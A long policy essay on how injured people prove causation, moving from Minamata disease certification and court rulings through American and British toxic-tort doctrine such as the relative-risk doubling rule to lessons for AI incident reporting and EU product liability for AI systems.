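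Money also played a part. In February 1991 Iwao Soichiro, an Environment Agency official, told a government advisory council that abandoning the criteria would bring many more applicants and could bankrupt Chisso. Kamata takes this as proof that officials had set the criteria to limit the company's costs. The remark came 14 years after the criteria, so it is better evidence of why the agency defended them than of why it wrote them.

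The fear of bankruptcy had some basis. If Chisso had paid 16 million yen to each of the nearly 18,000 applicants who had not been certified by 2004, the lump sums alone would have cost about 280 billion yen. At 2.6 million yen each, they would have cost about 46 billion. A bankrupt company could not have kept paying the pensions of patients already certified. The risk of bankruptcy was a reason to pay people less or have the state share the cost, but it had no bearing on whether mercury caused somebody's numbness. Officials used the same criteria to decide both causation and compensation.

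Some of the doctors involved had doubts. Igata Akihiro, who headed the advisory council's specialist committee on the disease, later said he felt "a certain shame" at the claim that people who failed certification were definitely not victims.

### What the courts decided

People have brought two kinds of lawsuit. In a suit for certification, they ask a court to overturn a governor's refusal to certify them, which would give them the full benefits of a certified patient. In a suit for damages, they seek money from the company, the state or the prefecture for causing the poisoning or failing to stop it. A court can award damages to someone who has never been certified.

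| Date | Court | Type of suit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2004 | Supreme Court | Damages | State and Kumamoto Prefecture liable for failing to stop the pollution |
| February 2012 | Fukuoka High Court | Certification | Kumamoto must certify a woman who had died |
| 2013 | Supreme Court | Certification | Lower court must reconsider a refusal |
| September 2023 | Osaka District Court | Damages | All 128 plaintiffs have the disease; 2.75 million yen each |
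| March 2024 | Kumamoto District Court | Damages | 25 of 144 plaintiffs have the disease; no payment |
| April 2024 | Niigata District Court | Damages | 26 of 47 plaintiffs have the disease; the company must pay |
| March 2026 | Niigata District Court | Certification | All eight claimants must be certified |
| April 2026 | Fukuoka High Court | Certification | All seven claimants lose |
| October 2026 | Osaka District Court | Certification and damages | One man must be certified; his damages claim against the state fails |

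In 2004 the Supreme Court held that the trade minister could and should have used his powers to control Chisso's wastewater by the end of 1959. The Kansai plaintiffs had sued in 1982, and 23 of them had died before they won. On the day of the judgment, ministry officials told the plaintiffs that the ruling had no bearing on the certification criteria. Kamata calls this hiding behind two definitions of one disease. The officials had a legal point, because the passages he quotes from the judgment concern the failure to regulate, not the criteria. But this meant a court could find that mercury had injured someone whom the certification system still treated as not having Minamata disease.

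The Japan Times' *Minamata victims exclusion overturned* (2012) reports that the Fukuoka High Court called the 1977 criteria "insufficient" and said they might have excluded people who had the disease. A year later, the Supreme Court called the criteria reasonable for deciding many claims quickly, since someone with a listed combination of symptoms needs no further proof of cause. But it held that a person without such a combination may still have the disease, and that no scientific proof rules it out when numbness is the only symptom. The lower court in that case had asked only whether the governor's decision was unreasonable. The Supreme Court told judges to examine the evidence themselves and decide whether mercury caused the particular person's symptoms.

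The judges also explained why the 1973 law makes Minamata patients prove more than some other victims of pollution. The law covers some illnesses with many possible causes, such as asthma. Nobody could prove that smoke from local factories caused one person's asthma, so asthma patients qualified for certification if they had lived or worked in a polluted area for long enough. Minamata disease has a single cause, so lawmakers thought individual proof was possible and required it.

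The Environment Ministry issued new guidance in March 2014 in response to the ruling, but the 1977 criteria remained in use.

In 2023 the Osaka District Court ruled for 128 plaintiffs who had lived around the Shiranui Sea, which includes Minamata Bay, and had not received relief under the 2009 law. According to Kumamoto Prefecture's *On the Osaka District Court Ruling* (2023), they won because the court accepted the epidemiological link between mercury and loss of feeling, accepted that symptoms can appear long after exposure, and found that people outside the areas listed in that law had also eaten contaminated fish. Each plaintiff had asked for 4.5 million yen and won 2.75 million. The state and prefecture owe this to only 122 of them, because the other six stopped eating contaminated fish before January 1960, when the failure to regulate became unlawful.

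The state, the prefecture and Chisso all appealed. The Environment Ministry objects in *On the District Court Rulings in the No More Minamata Suits* (2024) that the court accepted cases below the WHO's threshold and cases that began more than ten years after exposure, and that it recognized exposure over a wide area after 1969. The journalist Kono reports in *The State Appeals the Minamata Suit* (2023) that the ministry complained the ruling was unscientific.

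**The 2024 rulings.** Six months later the Kumamoto District Court reached the opposite result on similar claims. Jiji Press's *All Plaintiffs' Claims Dismissed* (2024) reports that the court put the longest delay between exposure and symptoms at about ten years and held that the right to damages expires 20 years after the disease begins. The court found that exposure had ended by 1973, so the disease could have begun no later than about 1983 and the right to sue would have expired by about 2003. The plaintiffs were complaining about a relief law passed in 2009, so these rules made it practically impossible for any of them to win.

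In April 2024, the Niigata District Court recognised just over half of the plaintiffs as Minamata disease patients and held that their claims had not expired. Japan Press Weekly's *Niigata district court orders chemical company to pay compensation to Minamata-disease patients* (2024) reports that the court ordered Showa Denko's successor to pay them. The appeal was still under way at the Tokyo High Court on 20 October 2026, according to *Early Relief for Minamata Victims* (2026), an article in the Communist Party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata.

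**Certification in 2026.** In March 2026, the Niigata District Court ordered the city and prefecture to certify all eight people who had sued, one of whom had died in 2021. On 23 April (date inferred from Pressenza, 2026), the Fukuoka High Court rejected the claims of seven people from the Minamata area.

The Fukuoka judges started from the 2013 ruling but read it narrowly. They reasoned that even if no one has proved that Minamata disease never causes numbness alone, that doesn't show that a particular person with only numbness has the disease. Claimants have the burden of proof, and if another illness might explain someone's numbness and doctors can't rule it out, the numbness becomes weaker evidence of mercury poisoning. The court accepted epidemiology as one factor in judging causation, but not as a replacement for examining the individual.

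That is a defensible reading. The 2013 ruling meant that a fixed list of symptoms was no longer the final test, but it left open how sure a court must be that a person has the disease. Someone who has numb hands and mild diabetes and grew up eating local fish could reasonably win before one panel of judges and lose before another.

The seven had already lost a separate suit for damages that began in 2007. Two of them won at first instance in 2014, but all seven lost on appeal in 2020, and the Supreme Court let that result stand in 2022. One of the two, a man born in 1954, had first applied for certification in 1995, according to the Kumamoto District Court's *Findings on Plaintiff A*. The prefecture took ten years to refuse his third application, from 2005.

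On 1 October 2026 the Osaka District Court ordered Kumamoto to certify a 74-year-old man who now lives in Osaka (Saitama Shimbun, *Court Orders Certification of 74-Year-Old Man as Minamata Patient*, 2026). Opposition politicians want a new relief law instead of more litigation. Their bill lapsed in both 2025 and 2026, and in November the Constitutional Democratic Party agreed to try again (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, *Constitutional Democrats Approve New Minamata Relief Bill*, 2026).

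### What carries over to AI incidents

Under the 1977 criteria, an applicant with a listed combination of symptoms at first needed no more proof to be recognized as having Minamata disease. Over time, officials began using the list to reject applicants who lacked a listed combination. The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents could come to be used in the same way. If companies treat a hospital stay, the easiest of its tests to check, as the only sign of serious harm to health, they will overlook people who became too ill to work but were never hospitalized. Regulators could reduce the risk by checking a sample of the cases that companies decide not to report.

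Limits on resources can also be mistaken for findings about harm. In Minamata, the company's ability to pay became mixed up with the medical question of who had the disease, and people the system could not afford to compensate received letters saying that mercury had not made them ill. The Commission is more honest about its "large scale" condition for rights violations, which it says is meant to limit the authorities' workload.

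The choice of experts also matters. One neurologist whose evidence the Fukuoka court relied on had sat on the official certification council for more than 30 years. Few other doctors had seen so many patients, but he was also helping to defend a system he had helped to run. In AI, the people who know most about a system usually work for the company that made it, so outside experts will struggle to challenge the company's first judgement about causation unless they can see its records.

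Past decisions also shape the evidence for later ones. In Minamata, having a certified relative strengthened a person's claim, so each refusal could weaken the claims of the rest of the family. Something similar could happen if an investigator judges a complaint about a companion app partly by whether similar ones were reported before. Earlier harms that fell below the reporting threshold would be missing, so the complaint would look like an isolated case.

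Cut-off dates are the closest parallel. The 2009 relief law excluded people according to where they lived, when they were born and when they applied, though neither date changed what mercury had done to them. The EU's exemption for older high-risk systems could have a similar effect. Two banks could wrongly refuse the same kinds of applicant in 2030, but only one bank's pattern of refusals might be reportable, because the other's software first went on sale before December 2027. Lawmakers need some starting date, but any date is more arbitrary when the harm develops slowly.

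### What does not carry over

Each outbreak of Minamata disease had one polluter, and only one substance could cause the disease. By contrast, someone who becomes isolated and deluded over a year may have used social media and chatbots from three companies, and may have been ill already. Even a generous rule like the one for asthma, which presumes a link based on time spent in a polluted area, would not determine which company should report or pay.

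Methylmercury is also measurable. Hair samples were taken from only some residents, often too late, but they gave doctors a measurement to debate. No test detects a chatbot's effect on a person's mind. But chat logs can record exactly what a system told someone and when, which is better evidence of exposure than anyone in Minamata had about the mercury in their fish. An injured person can use that evidence only if the company keeps the logs and hands them over.

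The most important difference is that certification brings compensation and an incident report does not. Japanese law already separates the two. *The Administrative Action about Minamata Disease in Japan Based on Food Sanitation Act* (Huang, 2021) describes a lawsuit in which Minamata plaintiffs tried to make officials carry out the investigation and report that the law requires after food poisoning. They argued that without it the true extent of the poisoning had never been established, which kept them from being recognized as victims. In January 2016 the Tokyo District Court dismissed the case, holding that such a report is an internal act of government that gives individuals no legal interest to enforce.

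Someone harmed by an AI system may be in a similar position. But separating reporting from compensation also removes the main financial reason for strict criteria, because a company doesn't owe anyone a pension just for reporting a doubtful case. Officials still need to limit their workload, but they can do that by deciding which reports to read first.

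## How do courts decide whether a toxic exposure harmed a particular person?

American judges face much the same question as the officials who certified Minamata patients. Someone who blames a chemical, a drug or a dust for an illness has to prove both that it can cause the disease (general causation) and that it caused their own case (specific causation). Specific causation is usually harder to prove because most diseases look the same whatever caused them. A few, such as Minamata disease and asbestosis (lung scarring caused by asbestos), result from only one kind of exposure, and lawyers call them signature diseases.

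Much of the evidence comes from epidemiology, the study of disease in populations. According to *The Swine Flu Vaccine and Guillain-Barré Syndrome* (2012), researchers developed epidemiological methods to prove general causation (whether an exposure can cause a disease), while courts are often more interested in specific causation (whether it caused this person's disease). *INFERENCE*, a paper on medical evidence in lawsuits, explains that courts move from general to specific causation by treating the claimant like a randomly selected member of the exposed group.

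### Why the risk has to more than double

Suppose a factory contaminates a town's water, and over the next 20 years 15 residents develop a certain cancer. Figures from similar towns suggest that 10 would have developed it anyway, so five cases are extra. If the contamination caused those five and no others, the chance that it caused any particular resident's cancer is 5 in 15, or 33%. The civil standard of proof is "more likely than not", so all 15 would lose if they sued, including the five the factory made ill.

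If 25 residents develop the cancer and 10 of them would have had it anyway, the probability that the exposure caused any one resident's cancer is 15 in 25, or 60%. All 25 win their cases, including those 10.

The general formula uses the relative risk (RR), which is the rate of disease among exposed people divided by the rate among comparable unexposed people. For every case that would have occurred without the exposure, there are RR cases with it, and RR − 1 of them are extra. So:

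probability that the exposure caused a given case = (RR − 1) / RR

If 10 residents would have fallen ill without the exposure, the relative risk (RR) is 1.5 when 15 fall ill and 2.5 when 25 do. At an RR of exactly 2, the probability that the exposure caused a particular resident's illness is one half. Courts require more than that, so a claimant who relies on statistics alone needs an RR above 2. *INFERENCE* puts a lifetime smoker's risk of lung cancer at 25 times a non-smoker's, which gives a probability of 24 in 25, or 96%, that smoking caused a lifetime smoker's lung cancer.

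Liability jumps at the threshold. If damages are $1 million per cancer, the factory's owner owes nothing when 20 residents get cancer and $21 million when 21 do.

### How American courts have used the rule

US forces sprayed the herbicide Agent Orange in Vietnam, and veterans who blamed it for cancers and other illnesses sued the manufacturers. The companies settled with most of them in May 1984 for $180 million. Judge Weinstein (1984) explained in *In re Agent Orange Product Liability Litigation* why the veterans would probably have struggled at trial. Even if they could show that the herbicide had injured them as a group, probably no individual veteran could show that it had caused his own illness. On the statistics, every exposed veteran with a particular cancer could win if the herbicide had raised the rate of that cancer by more than 100%, and none could otherwise. The evidence might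 support any increase from 80% to 120%, so thousands of claims could depend on which figure in that range a court accepted.

Some judges wanted more than statistics. Under what Weinstein called the "strong" version of the civil standard, a claimant also needs evidence specific to their own case, however high the relative risk. For mass exposures he preferred the "weak" version, which accepts statistics alone, because evidence about an individual is also probabilistic and seldom exists in such cases. South Korea's Supreme Court took something closer to the strong view in 2014, when it declined to attribute two smokers' lung cancers to smoking on the basis of epidemiological evidence. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a commentary on that decision, argues that a relative risk above 2 proved the smokers' case on the balance of probabilities, unless something about them made the studies a poor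 guide.

In May 1985 Weinstein dismissed the claims of veterans who had opted out of the settlement, none of whom could prove what had caused their illness. He also ruled against Anna Lilley, a veteran's widow.

**Bendectin in California.** About 17.5 million pregnant American women took Bendectin for morning sickness between 1957 and 1982. Two children born with limb defects sued the manufacturer. In 1993 the US Supreme Court set a new test for scientific evidence in their case and sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Kozinski (1995), in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.*, wrote for that court that the children had to show the drug "more than doubled" the likelihood of such defects. Limb defects occur in about one birth in 1,000, so they had to show a rate above two in 1,000 among mothers who took the drug. None of their statistical experts put the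 rate that high.

Kozinski went further and wrote that a relative risk below 2 "actually tends to disprove legal causation". That is right only if the formula gives the true probability of causation. *Epidemiological evidence in law* treats the result as a lower bound, so a figure under 50% does not by itself show that causation is less likely than not.

In *Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Havner* (1997), the Texas Supreme Court found the evidence that Bendectin had caused Kelly Havner's birth defect legally insufficient. According to Mondaq's *Texas Supreme Court Imposes Strict Standards Governing Use of Epidemiological Evidence*, the ruling requires statistically significant studies that show a doubled risk at a dose and duration comparable to the claimant's. The court also denied that a doubled risk was a "litmus test" and told judges to consider all the evidence.

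The requirement proved strict in practice. A jury awarded $7 million, plus punitive damages, to the family of Leonel Garza, who had died at 71 while taking the painkiller Vioxx. Hecht (2011), writing for the same court in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Felicia Garza, et al.*, reversed the award because the evidence did not meet *Havner*'s requirements. Hecht also notes that Garza had suffered a heart attack 20 years earlier, which did not help his family's case.

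The Bendectin rulings are a poor test of the doubling rule, because the claimants' larger problem was general causation, or whether the drug can cause birth defects at all. As Kozinski noted, every published study had concluded that it does not. The Ninth Circuit recognised this difference in 2002 in a case about the Hanford nuclear site in Washington State. Because nobody disputed that radiation can cause cancer, it reversed a trial judge who had required people living near the site to show that their exposure had doubled their risk.

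### What can make the formula wrong

The formula assumes that the exposure caused every extra case and no others, and that the claimant resembles the people in the study. Either assumption can be wrong, and the error can favour the claimant or the defendant.

The extra cases may have another cause. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), written for American judges, describes an invented study in which drinkers get emphysema, a lung disease, twice as often as non-drinkers. The difference disappears when the researchers separate smokers from non-smokers. Among smokers, 8.1% of both drinkers and non-drinkers have the disease. Among non-smokers, about 2% of both groups do. Drinkers only seemed to be at higher risk because more of them smoked. A court that applied the formula to the original result would blame alcohol for about half the drinkers' emphysema, although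 alcohol caused none of it.

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins made the best-known objection on the claimants' side, including in *Epidemiology, Justice, and the Probability of Causation* (2000). The formula counts only extra cases, but an exposure can also bring forward a disease that someone would have had later. Suppose that in the town where 15 residents developed cancer, the contamination caused five extra cases and made six of the other 10 residents ill several years early. It would then have harmed 11 of the 15 (73%), but a study that counts cases at the end of the 20 years would find only the five extra, which gives a probability of 33%.

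People who fell ill earlier because of the contamination have a valid claim under the but-for test. A woman who gets cancer at 55 instead of 63 would not have had it at 55 without the contamination. Her damages should be smaller than those of someone who would otherwise never have fallen ill, but she gets nothing under the formula.

Defence lawyers reply that researchers can detect when an exposure hastens disease. The lawyer Nathan Schachtman argues in *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015), a post on his blog Tortini, that researchers have several methods for calculating relative risk within specific periods after first exposure. If a chemical moves cancers from people's sixties to their fifties, a study of people in their fifties will find many more cases than expected. This answers part of the objection, but some hastening is almost invisible in the data. Suppose 10 people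 a year would fall ill, and an exposure makes each of them ill a year sooner. There are 20 cases in the first year and then 10 a year, as before, so the relative risk in every later year is 1 even though the exposure hastened every case.

The objection is weaker for some injuries than for others. Gold, Green and Sanders (2016), in *Scientific Evidence of Factual Causation*, a teaching module for law students, point out that nothing can accelerate a birth defect, so the objection would not have helped the Bendectin claimants. For many chronic adult diseases, they write, studies cannot separate cases that an exposure hastened from cases that would not otherwise have occurred.

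An exposure that protects some people while harming others can also make the formula's result too low. If the contaminated water prevented four of the 10 expected cancers and caused nine others, the town would still have 15 cases, five more than expected, but the contamination would have caused 60% of the 15.

A relative risk is an average, and the risk to individuals can be much higher or lower. Gold and colleagues quote the example of a substance that raises the risk fivefold in 10% of people and by a tenth in everyone else. The average relative risk is about 1.5, below the threshold of 2 in the doubling rule, so every claimant loses. But for someone in the sensitive 10%, the probability that the substance caused their disease is 80%, and about a third of all patients are in that group. Those patients would win if a test could identify them.

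Gold and colleagues use figures in which smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by about 10, asbestos by about 5, and the two together by about 60. An asbestos worker who smokes therefore has about six times the risk of a smoker who wasn't exposed to asbestos, which gives an 83% probability that asbestos was a cause of the worker's cancer. The same calculation gives 92% for smoking. The percentages add up to more than 100 because many of these cancers needed both exposures, so a tobacco company and an asbestos company can each correctly say that the other's product was a cause and still be liable.

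A court may let experts apply a study's findings to people unlike those studied. One study of phenylpropanolamine, an ingredient of appetite suppressants, found that women aged 18 to 49 who took it had about 17 times the odds of a bleeding stroke. The margin of error ran from 1.5 to 182, so the probability that the drug caused a given woman's stroke could have been anywhere from about 34% to over 99%. In 2003 a federal judge, Barbara Rothstein, let experts extend the finding to men, children and older women because doctors routinely extrapolate this way. She was ruling on general causation, meaning whether the drug can cause strokes in those groups. Estimating the probability that it caused one man's stroke would need much stronger assumptions, since his normal risk of stroke differs from that of the women in the study.

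### Ruling out other causes

Commentary in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American injury law by the American Law Institute, advises courts not to require a doubled risk, provided there is good evidence of general causation. It also advises them to let the parties refine the group figure with facts about the claimant. Michael Green helped write the Restatement, the judges' guide and the teaching module, so their agreement on this point is not independent support.

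Some courts had already reached the same view. In *Landrigan v. Celotex* (1992), the widow of an asbestos insulator blamed his colon cancer on his work, though the relative risk was only about 1.55. New Jersey's Supreme Court held that a relative risk of 2.0 was one piece of evidence among others, not a "password" to a finding of causation. It sent the case back for the trial judge to reconsider the experts' reasoning, including their view that the insulator had none of the other known risk factors.

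Those experts used a method called *differential etiology*. A doctor lists every plausible cause of the patient's disease, then uses tests, medical history and records of exposure to eliminate as many as possible. If only the defendant's substance remains, the doctor concludes that it probably caused the disease. Each item on the list must be able to cause the disease, so the method cannot prove general causation.

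Ruling out other causes helps more when more cases have a known cause. In the town with 15 cancers and 10 expected, doctors might be able to test for a gene that caused seven of the 10 expected cases and none of the five extra ones. A resident with cancer who tests negative would then be one of eight, five of whom the contamination made ill, so the probability that it caused her cancer would rise from 33% to 63% and she would win. If the gene caused only two of the 10, she would be one of 13, the probability would be 38%, and she would lose. Ruling out known causes does little for birth defects, most of which have no known cause. The only expert who would say that Bendectin had caused the children's defects never explained how he had excluded other causes, and the Ninth Circuit held his testimony inadmissible.

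Even Kozinski's version of the rule lets a claimant combine a low relative risk with other evidence. In a footnote, he imagined a study in which smoking multiplies the risk of a birth defect by 1.5 and drinking multiplies it by 1.8. A claimant who smokes but never drinks might compare herself only with other non-drinkers and show that smoking had more than doubled her own risk.

The Vermont Supreme Court's decision in *Estate of George v. Vermont League of Cities and Towns* (2010), which Gold and colleagues reproduce, shows how differently judges can apply that principle. A man who had worked for a city fire department for 36 years died of non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, and his estate sought workers' compensation. Six of the eight studies the estate's experts used found a relative risk below 2, and an analysis that combined the studies put it at 1.51, which implies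 a 34% probability that his work caused the cancer. The majority held that the trial judge could reasonably use 2.0 as a benchmark and exclude the experts' testimony, which did not explain how they had weighed the studies.

Chief Justice Paul Reiber, who dissented with one colleague, thought a jury should have heard them. The firefighter had served much longer than the average man in the studies and had worked in years when crews often went without breathing equipment. He had a type of lymphoma that scientists associate with solvents, including some that fires release, and he showed no sign of the immune disorders that are its main known risk factor. Two of the studies found relative risks of 3.27 and 5.6.

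Reiber had the better argument on exposure, because a relative risk for average firefighters is a poor guide to the risk for an unusually exposed one. But the majority was right to want an explanation from one of the doctors, who testified that a 40-year career at least approximately doubled the risk and did not explain how he got that figure from the published studies.

Genetic tests may make such estimates more precise, and they can help either side. Schachtman's *The 4th Reference Manual's Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease* (Tortini, 2026) cites an August 2025 Illinois trial over the heartburn drug Zantac, in which the jury found for the manufacturer. The claimant, a man with bowel cancer, had not taken a test for a genetic mutation. Schachtman argues that a claimant who avoids such a test may not have met the burden of proof if the mutation could completely explain the disease. His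 argument is stronger for mutations that nearly always cause the disease than for the more common ones that only make people susceptible. A susceptible person may have fallen ill because of the exposure, although Schachtman rightly adds that normal processes in the body can also set off the disease.

### What a jury gets to hear

Many toxic-exposure cases end before trial, when a judge excludes the claimant's experts. Federal judges decide whether to allow expert testimony under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Since 1 December 2023, the rule has expressly required whoever calls an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets its conditions, which include enough facts and a reliable method, reliably applied. According to *Science, evidence, law, and justice*, this change will probably be only a modest help to judges, who often lack the training to assess scientific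 work.

The new wording could cause confusion because "more likely than not" now applies to two questions. The judge decides whether the expert's method is probably reliable, and the jury decides whether the exposure probably caused the illness. An expert can use a reliable method and conclude that the relative risk is 1.5. That opinion may not be enough to win the case, but it can be part of a stronger argument. Reiber criticised the Vermont trial judge for confusing the two questions by, in effect, requiring each study to prove the whole claim.

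The drafters of the 2023 amendment wanted judges to be stricter about whether an expert's conclusions follow from the data, and criticised courts for leaving that question to juries. But appeals courts still reverse judges for excluding too much expert testimony. Tortini's *Acetaminophen Part 5* (2026) reports that on 13 July 2026 the Second Circuit, another federal appeals court, reversed the exclusion of three experts who link use of the painkiller acetaminophen in pregnancy to autism and attention disorders. The court called the exclusion "manifestly erroneous". Schachtman considers the ruling badly mistaken.

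Judges can also consult the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*. The fourth edition (Kagan, Kaye and colleagues, 2025) appeared on 31 December 2025, 14 years after the previous one, with new guides to computer science and artificial intelligence. The National Academies' *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025) explains how three kinds of evidence fit together. Exposure scientists estimate how much of a substance entered someone's body, toxicologists study what a given dose does in animals and cells, and epidemiologists compare groups of people. According to Schachtman, the new epidemiology chapter devotes less than four pages to genetic studies and expresses doubt that they will soon revolutionise proof of causation.

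### In defence of a fixed line

The doubling rule follows from the burden of proof. If nothing distinguishes the 15 residents from each other, a court has to treat them alike. Compensating all of them would be a mistake in 10 cases, and compensating none would be a mistake in five. With 25 ill residents, compensating everyone would still be a mistake in 10 cases, but compensating no one would be a mistake in 15. Where statistics are the only evidence and the formula is accurate, the rule minimizes wrong decisions. It is also predictable and cheap to apply.

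Kozinski admitted that the rule was unjust, because some people injured by a drug would get nothing. But he thought the alternative was unfair too, since it would compensate everyone the drug might have affected, most of whom it had not injured. He left the choice to the states.

The American Public Health Association complained in 2004 that courts were misapplying science by requiring every study of causation to show a doubled risk. Schachtman replies in Tortini's *Bias Everywhere* (2026) that a small relative risk can often establish general causation, but that attributing one claimant's illness to the exposure often requires a relative risk above 2. The distinction is fair, and it shows where *Havner* goes too far. A court that requires a doubled risk before it treats a study as reliable evidence of causation can reject good proof that a substance is harmful at all.

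The main weakness of the defence is that mistakes in mass-exposure cases all favour the same side. Weinstein thought the all-or-nothing rule fair for unrelated accidents, where a company will wrongly win some cases and wrongly lose others. But when thousands of people have the same exposure, the company wins or loses every case. Suppose a million people take a drug that raises the rate of a disease by 90%, and 1,000 of them would have had the disease anyway. The drug makes another 900 people ill, and the company owes them nothing. If the drug had raised the rate by 110%, the company would have had to compensate all 2,100 people with the disease, though the drug made only 1,100 of them ill.

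### Paying without individual proof

Weinstein suggested paying every claimant a share of their damages equal to the probability of causation. In his example, doctors find 1,100 cancers in an exposed population where they would have expected 1,000, so the probability that the exposure caused any one patient's cancer is about 9%. If the damages for each cancer are $1 million, the manufacturers pay $100 million in total and each patient receives about $90,000. The companies pay for the harm they caused and no more, but 100 people get a small fraction of their losses and 1,000 people receive money for a disease they would have had anyway.

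He also saw that the proposal needs a way to exclude chance. The number of cancers in such a population varies by about 32 by chance alone, so an extra 100 cases is probably a real effect, while an extra 50 could easily be chance. A court might therefore find no liability for 50 extra cases.

A court could also make the defendant disprove causation. In *Allen v. United States* (1984), a federal judge in Utah put this burden on the US government in a lawsuit about fallout from nuclear tests, but an appeals court reversed the decision on other grounds. Weinstein objected that a defendant rarely has proof about individuals either, so it could end up paying for every case of illness in the area, far more than it caused.

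In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court relaxed the requirement that a plaintiff prove which company's product harmed her. Doctors had prescribed the hormone DES to pregnant women, and some of their daughters developed a rare cancer of the vagina or cervix. Roughly 200 companies had made DES, and few daughters could find out which one had made the pills their mothers took. The court allowed a daughter to sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Under this rule, known as market share liability, each company had to pay a share of her damages that matched its share of sales, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills her mother took.

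A company may therefore pay a woman who was never exposed to its pills, but its total payments should roughly match the harm it caused. If a firm sold 20% of the DES and 100 daughters each win $1 million, it pays $200,000 in each case, or $20 million in total. It would owe the same if courts could identify the 20 women it injured. The estimate is only as accurate as the sales records. Companies could owe more in Michigan, where the Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that a claimant could collect the full sum from any one of them.

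*Sindell* does not help someone who cannot prove that the substance itself made them ill. The DES daughters could usually prove this because, as Weinstein noted, their type of cancer was almost unknown among women whose mothers had not taken the drug.

British courts have gone furthest in accepting a material increase in risk as grounds for liability in cases about mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, usually decades after exposure. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers had breathed asbestos dust at several employers, and scientists could not determine which exposure had triggered the cancer. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that each employer who had negligently and materially increased the risk was liable. Four years later, in *Barker v Corus*, it limited each employer's liability to its share of the total risk. Within months, Parliament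 reversed that limit for mesothelioma, so any solvent employer or its insurer can again be required to pay the full amount, including the shares of companies that no longer exist.

The effect is clearest in *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), which concerned an office worker at a factory that made steel drums. Her asbestos exposure there raised her risk of mesothelioma by 18% above the risk from asbestos in the general environment. Under the formula, the probability that the factory was responsible is 15%. The employer asked the UK Supreme Court to require a doubled risk, but the court refused and upheld full damages. If her damages had been £200,000, a proportional rule would have cost the employer about £30,000. In Texas, her family would have got nothing, because the state's Supreme Court held in 2014 that mesothelioma claimants must normally show that the defendant's product more than doubled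 the risk.

The British exception is narrow. Laleng and Feeny (2021) explain in *Law and Epidemiological Evidence* that the judges in *Sienkiewicz* differed on the doubling test, that their views on it were not part of the binding decision, and that people still refer to the test in other cases.

The table applies each approach to the contaminated town, with $1 million in damages for each cancer and one company at fault.

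| Approach | 15 cancers, 5 of them extra | 25 cancers, 15 of them extra |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that the company caused | $5 million | $15 million |
| Risk must more than double | Pays nothing | Pays $25 million |
| Damages in proportion to probability | Pays $5 million | Pays $15 million |
| Any material increase in risk, full damages | Pays $15 million | Pays $25 million |
| Public compensation scheme with a presumption | Pays nothing unless the law charges it | Pays nothing unless the law charges it |

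Market share does not appear because it matters only when several companies could have made the product.

**Presumptions for veterans.** The Agent Orange settlement paid about 52,000 veterans or survivors an average of only about $3,800 each. Congress then passed the Agent Orange Act of 1991, under which the government presumes that veterans who served in Vietnam between January 1962 and May 1975 were exposed. If a veteran later has a disease on an official list, the government normally presumes that military service caused it, so the veteran does not need to provide a hair sample, expert testimony or evidence of relative risk.

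Scientists still influence the list. The Institute of Medicine's *Veterans and Agent Orange* (1994), the first of a series of reviews, examined whether each disease was statistically associated with herbicides. Under the 1991 law, the government was to add a disease if the credible evidence for an association at least equalled the credible evidence against it. This test is easier to meet than one requiring a doubled risk, because the evidence can be evenly balanced and any real increase in risk is enough.

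The presumption costs the manufacturers nothing because taxpayers fund the benefits, which can be expensive when the disease is common. In 2010, when the government extended the presumption to coronary heart disease, Parkinson's disease and some leukaemias, it estimated the cost at about $42 billion over 10 years. Many of the veterans with heart disease would have had it at their age even if they had never gone to Vietnam. Congress can reasonably accept paying for those cases because the government sent the veterans to war, but a court could not easily justify making a private company pay on the same terms.

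South Korea has put some of the burden of proof on polluters. According to *Evidence integration on health damage for humidifier disinfectant exposure*, its Supreme Court requires only probable causation in pollution cases. If a pollutant reached someone who then suffered harm, the polluter is liable unless it proves that the substance was harmless or below a safe level. A special act adds a legal presumption of causation for people who fell ill after using disinfectants in household humidifiers. A company under such a rule pays for some illnesses it did not cause, but it has a reason to keep good records of what it released.

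## How do injured people prove that an AI system harmed them?

People who sue over AI systems, like people who sue over chemicals, have to show that the product can cause the kind of harm they suffered and that it did so in their case. But the evidence in AI cases is different. No published study appears to have measured how far chatbots raise the risk of suicide or psychosis, if they raise it at all, but a company's servers may hold every word a particular user and chatbot exchanged. Claimants also have to show that the law compensates their kind of harm, and many fail at that step before anyone discusses causes.

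### What EU product liability pays for

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products, including software, even if the manufacturers were not careless. In the recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, lawmakers write that courts should treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer.

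The directive applies only to products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026, so the 1985 rules, which do not mention software, still govern the AI systems people use today. A substantial modification counts as a new release, whether it comes from a software update or the system's own continued learning, so a chatbot launched in 2022 could come under the new rules when its developer next replaces the underlying model. Courts will have to decide which changes are substantial.

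A person can claim for three types of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and things used only for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that the person does not use for work.

The directive sets no minimum loss, whereas the 1985 rules excluded small property losses. Its test for psychological harm is also easier to meet than the one in the European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents. Lawmakers had in mind medically certified damage that affects the person's general health and could require therapy. A man who develops a panic disorder after months of using a companion app, but keeps going to work, could claim damages even though his injury is too mild to meet the Commission's reporting test. He would have no claim if he were miserable but had no diagnosis.

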